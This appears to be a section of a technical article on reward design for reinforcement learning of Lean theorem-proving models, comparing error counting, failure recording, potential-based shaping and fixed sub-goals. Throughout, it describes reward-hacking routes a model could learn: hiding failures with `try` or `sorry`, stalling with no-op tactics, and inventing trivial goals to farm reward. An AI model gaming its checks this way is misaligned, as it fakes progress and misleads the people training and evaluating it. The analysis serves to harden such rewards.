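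A pipeline could apply the same trick by replacing `try nlinarith` with `first | nlinarith | sorry`. In the example, the linter would then report `nlinarith` only once, even though it failed on three goals, because the word occurs once in the text. If `nlinarith` proved A and B but not C, the linter would report nothing, since the tactic changed something. The `sorry` also closes goals that later tactics might have proved, so the trick is safe only at the end of a block.

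### Tools for accepted proofs

Two tools use these linters to clean up proofs. AXLE's `simplify_theorems` deletes tactics that the linters flag and `have` statements whose results the proof never uses. In an example from Axiom Math's *simplify_theorems*, the tool shortens `rfl <;> rfl` to `rfl` and reports that it removed one unused tactic. It repeats its passes until nothing changes, because one deletion can make another possible. Xin and colleagues explain that it rolls back if a pass introduces an error, so it never breaks a working proof.

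LeanPolish, the program that Bourigault ran on proofs from several provers, handles chains in a similar way. If a file contains `<;>`, LeanPolish does up to three rounds of rerunning the file with Lean's default linters on and deleting the flagged tactics from the chains. Edits that work separately can conflict, so it applies a compatible set, runs the whole file, traces any errors to particular edits and chooses again. For benchmark proofs, it then compiles the result in a fresh Lean process.

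The deletion steps are better suited to a reward than LeanPolish's search for shorter tactics. The search tries up to 15 alternatives for each tactic that closes a goal and puts time limits on the slow ones, so the result depends partly on how busy the machine is. A length-based reward that used this search could score the same proof differently from one run to the next.

Normalising attempts takes a moderate amount of compute. LeanPolish processed 29,750 files in about an hour on a 96-core machine. At that rate, the 8,192 attempts in one training step of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 would take about 17 minutes.

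### Why failed proofs are harder to rewrite

Both tools assume that the proof they receive already works. If an error appears after a rewrite, the tool can therefore blame the rewrite and undo it. In a failed proof, a new error could be a failure that the original proof hid, or the rewrite could have introduced it.

Unwrapping `try` can cause that damage. Suppose `nlinarith` proves A and B but not C, and an assumption `hC` proves C:

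```lean
refine ⟨?_, ?_, ?_⟩ <;> try nlinarith
exact hC
```

This proof is correct. Without `try`, the chain fails on C and Lean never reaches `exact hC`. A program that compares the two versions would restore the `try`. But suppose the last line is `exact hD`, where `hD` proves something else. The original attempt then has one error, a type mismatch in the last line. Removing `try` also gives one error, but at `nlinarith`, whose failure on C was harmless. To avoid this, the program must record what happened on each goal and write `<;> [nlinarith, nlinarith, skip]`, so that `nlinarith` is skipped only on the goal where it failed.

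Unwrapping also gives the model a new way to hide errors. Suppose it writes `try linarith` as the first line, followed by `refine` and three failing bullets. The original attempt has three errors, but once the program removes `try`, `linarith` fails immediately and Lean skips the rest of the block, leaving one error. The program should use the higher of the error counts before and after unwrapping, or it can run the caught tactic on its own, starting from the saved proof state, which is how LeanPolish tests its candidate tactics.

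The linters are also less reliable on failed proofs. Yang (2025), in *Disable `linter.unusedTactic` in errored proofs*, complained that after an error, Lean flagged the failing line as unused and every later line as unreachable. Other users traced the change to version 4.19.0 and expected a fix. With that version, a program that deleted every flagged tactic would delete the failing one and everything after it. The program would then hide the original error, because Lean would report only unsolved goals.

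Deleting unused facts is also risky, because a useful intermediate fact in an unfinished proof can look unused when the steps that need it don't exist yet. Rothgang (2025) gave an example in *unusedHaveSuffices linter in the presence of sorries*. Sebastian Ullrich, a Lean developer, replied that the linter for unused variables switches itself off when a proof contains `sorry` and that similar linters should do the same. A pipeline should likewise delete unused text only from accepted proofs.

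AXLE has a separate tool for failing proofs, `repair_proofs`. One of its steps removes any tactics that come after the last goal is closed. This normalisation is sound because a surplus `assumption` on its own line then causes no error, just as it already causes none after `<;>`. Another step tries to prove the remaining goals. A reward shouldn't use that step, because the model would get credit for the tool's work.

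### Recording the failures that Lean catches

If Lean records a caught failure when it happens, a pipeline doesn't need to reconstruct it later. A record in the message log would be lost, because Lean restores the log to its earlier state when it catches an exception. A recorder can instead use a mutable reference, which is memory that Lean doesn't restore. Each entry would hold the tactic's position, the goal it ran on and the kind of error. The visible messages would not change.

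The pipeline could insert its own versions of `try`, `first`, `repeat` and `any_goals` that write to this record. It should run ordinary Lean first and use the recording versions only on attempts that ordinary Lean rejects. The verdict then never depends on modified commands, and accepted proofs need no extra computation.

Most of the added time comes from running rejected attempts a second time. In a test by Xin and colleagues on an eight-core machine, AXLE compiled about two proofs per second, so compiling 8,192 attempts once would take about 65 minutes. On hard problems, where nearly every attempt fails, the recorder would almost double that time. Producing the record itself takes little time if it leaves out the full text of each error. In Massot's thread, Kyle Miller proposed an interactive mode and mentioned that tactics might produce time-consuming diagnostic messages only in that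 mode.

A larger problem is the number of harmless failures, because automatic tactics work by trying things that mostly fail. Bourigault's published LeanPolish data includes the failed candidates, and for each tactic that LeanPolish replaced, about four alternatives had failed on the same goal. A recorder that caught every exception inside `aesop` would mostly measure how much `aesop` searched, and penalising the total would teach the model to avoid search tactics. Miller suggested that tactics which run other tactics could switch to a non-interactive mode that doesn't log incidental errors. Similarly, a recorder could count only the combinators that appear in the model's own text.

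Tactics that catch errors also catch harmless failures. Every `repeat` ends with one, and in `apply foo <;> try assumption`, the `assumption` normally fails on the main goal. A simple filter counts a caught failure only if its goal is still open at the end of the attempt, so the failed `assumption` doesn't count if a later tactic proves the main goal. The filter has to match goals by their internal identifiers, which has been more reliable since Lean 4.31.0.

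The records for `first` also need care, because they contain nothing about the alternatives after the one that succeeded. Bourigault describes how this misled training in LeanPolish, which tried its alternatives in a fixed order and recorded the failures before each success. A model trained on these records to pick the successful alternative was right 100% of the time, but so was a rule that ignored the mathematics and picked whichever came last in the order. When LeanPolish ran every alternative and the task was to find the shortest acceptable one, the rule was never right and a trained model was right 70% of the time. Running them all took only 1.1 to 1.3 times as long. A developer who trains a model on recorded failures should run every alternative or mark the untried ones as unknown.

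In the "A and B and C" example, the recorder finds three caught failures in the chain with `try` and three in the separate `have` statements. Adding these to the reported errors would count the same failures twice, giving the chain four errors and the `have` statements six, so both would score worse than the bullets. If a caught failure instead replaces the unsolved-goals error for the same goal, four attempts have three errors each. The attempt that stops after `refine` still has one, because it never ran a tactic that could fail. To remove its advantage, the reward has to penalise each unsolved goal, and the score then no longer depends on which tactics failed.

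### Scoring goals with a potential

A reward based on goals can use the method of Ng, Harada and Russell, called potential-based shaping. If Φ(s) is the potential of proof state s, a tactic that takes the proof from s to s′ earns

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, the rewards for an attempt with N tactics add up to

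$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \bigl(\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr) = \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0),$$

since every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

Suppose Φ depends only on the open goals and their assumptions. A no-op tactic leaves these unchanged, so s′ = s and, with γ = 1, F = 0. `skip`, a `try nlinarith` that fails, and any number of copies of either therefore earn nothing. With a smaller γ, F may not be zero. If Φ is minus the number of open goals and three are open, then with γ = 0.99 a no-op earns 0.99 × (−3) + 3 = 0.03, so the model could earn a little reward by stalling.

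A bare `nlinarith` that fails must also earn zero, or hiding the failure would still change the score. Lean's error recovery closes the failed goal with a placeholder, so a pipeline that only read the list of open goals afterwards would count the failed goal as proved. The pipeline must treat every placeholder as an open goal. AXLE's `sorry2lemma` does this by turning the goal at each `sorry`, and at each position where Lean reported an error, into a separate lemma.

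Shaping is guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged only if every attempt ends at the same potential, usually zero. All attempts at a theorem then get the same total shaping reward, −Φ(s₀), so the totals can't rank failed attempts. Shaping can only shift credit between the tactics within an attempt. To rank failed attempts, the developer has to let the final potential reflect what remains unproved and give up the guarantee. No-op tactics still earn zero, but training may now favour attempts that reach a good potential over attempts that are more likely to become a full proof.

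### Kim and Yun's potential

Kim and Yun work out their potential backwards from the rewards, not from the goals, using

$$\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) = r_t,$$

where r_t is the score of the tactic that leads from s_t to s_{t+1}. Any list of scores fits this equation, so the equation puts no limit on what a tactic can earn. A `skip` before the first error in a failed proof scores −0.05, and the same `skip` in an accepted proof scores 1. The goals are identical before and after it, so no potential that depends only on the goals could produce either score.

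Kim and Yun define a state as the text written so far, so `skip` does lead to a new state. But the potential of a text then depends on what the model writes after it, so the guarantee still fails, though Kim and Yun don't claim it.

They also describe an ideal potential, the probability that an attempt will end in a valid proof. They calculate it as

$$V(s_t) = \prod_{k>t} q(s_{k-1}),$$

where q is the probability that the next tactic raises no error. The formula assumes that an attempt without errors succeeds. An attempt that catches all its errors and ends with unsolved goals violates exactly this assumption. Under the formula, V also never falls after a tactic that raises no error, even if the tactic leads to a goal that can't be proved.

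The true probability of success would be an excellent potential. A no-op wouldn't change it, and a step to an unprovable goal would reduce it to zero. A developer could estimate it by sampling several completions from each state and counting the successes, an approach that Kim and Yun mention from other work on reasoning. But this takes a lot of compute, and it gives the least information on hard problems. If the model can finish a proof from some state once in a hundred tries, eight samples will all fail 92% of the time, and the estimate will be zero.

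### What a count of goals misses

Using minus the number of open goals as the potential takes much less compute, but it penalises useful steps. In the example, `refine` replaces one goal with three, so the potential falls from −1 to −3 and the step earns −2. Each part that the model then proves earns +1. An attempt that proves A and B ends with a potential of −1, the same as an attempt that does nothing.

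A floor at zero, as in the state-change term that Ji and colleagues tested, removes the penalty for splitting a goal, but it also stops the penalty for opening a goal from cancelling the reward for closing it. A model could state a trivial fact as a new goal without penalty and then get a reward for proving it. With the plain potential, it would lose 1 for opening the goal and gain 1 for closing it.

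The developer could instead give the original goal a weight of 1 and divide the weight equally whenever a tactic splits a goal. Splitting would then earn nothing, and proving A would earn a third. But the weights depend on how the model splits the goal. If it separates A from "B and C" first, A gets half. The model can also turn the goal G into "True and G" and earn half the weight for proving `True`. If it does this five times, it earns 97% of the weight and still has to prove G.

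Counting goals also doesn't show whether they are provable. In the earlier proof of "a or b" from a proof of b, `apply Or.inl` replaces the goal with a. The count stays at one, so the step is neither rewarded nor penalised, although the proof can no longer succeed. If two goals share an unknown number, a tactic can lower the count by closing one goal with a value that makes the other false.

### Fixing the parts in advance

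It is safer for the pipeline to set which parts count before the model starts, as Ma and colleagues did with the obligations in Dafny programs. For "A and B and C", the pipeline can state A, B and C as three separate theorems, send each proof to a strict checker, and reward the model for the share that pass. The model can't add easy parts or change how much each part counts, and no error message affects the score.

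The table applies each method to the example, with a penalty of 0.1 for each error or goal. The figures assume that a caught failure replaces the unsolved-goals error for the same goal, and the column for parts proved assumes that the model makes the same attempt on each part separately. As before, the error counts are derived from Lean's rules, not from running the code.

| Attempt | Unwrap `try`, count errors | Count reported and caught failures | Count goals left | Share of fixed parts proved | Binary reward |
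|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullets | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain chain | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.10 or −0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Chain with `try` | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate `have`s with `try` | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| `refine` alone | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| `skip` alone | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Bullets, with A proved | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.33 | 0 |

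The plain chain fails as a single command, so it has two possible values in the goals column. A program that returns to the state before the chain finds one goal, while a program that counts the places where `nlinarith` failed finds three.

In the first three columns, the chain with `try` no longer scores better than the bullets, but `skip` alone scores better than a proof of A. Training on these rewards could teach the model to attempt less. Only the share of fixed parts ranks the proof of A above every attempt that proves nothing. The binary reward gives all seven attempts zero, so it can't be gamed this way, but the model learns nothing from the group.

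Rewarding the share of parts proved also works when the group contains a full proof. If one attempt proves everything, another proves only A and two prove nothing, the rewards are 1, 0.33, 0 and 0. The advantages are about +1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82, so training favours the full proof and neither favours nor penalises the partial one.

Most theorems don't divide so neatly. If a theorem has a single conclusion, the share of parts proved is the same as the binary reward, so the pipeline needs to get intermediate steps elsewhere, such as from a proof sketch. Xin and colleagues show how this works on a lemma about greatest common divisors. A language model's first attempt contained two `have` steps and didn't compile. AXLE turned each step into a separate lemma, with the first step as an assumption of the second lemma. The model proved one lemma, `repair_proofs` proved the other with a single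 tactic, and AXLE merged the results into a complete proof.

For a reward, the steps would have to come from one sketch that every attempt in the group shares. If each attempt supplied its own sketch, the model could choose steps that are easy to prove but don't help prove the theorem. With a fixed sketch, however, an attempt that finds a different route to the theorem gets no reward until the proof is complete.
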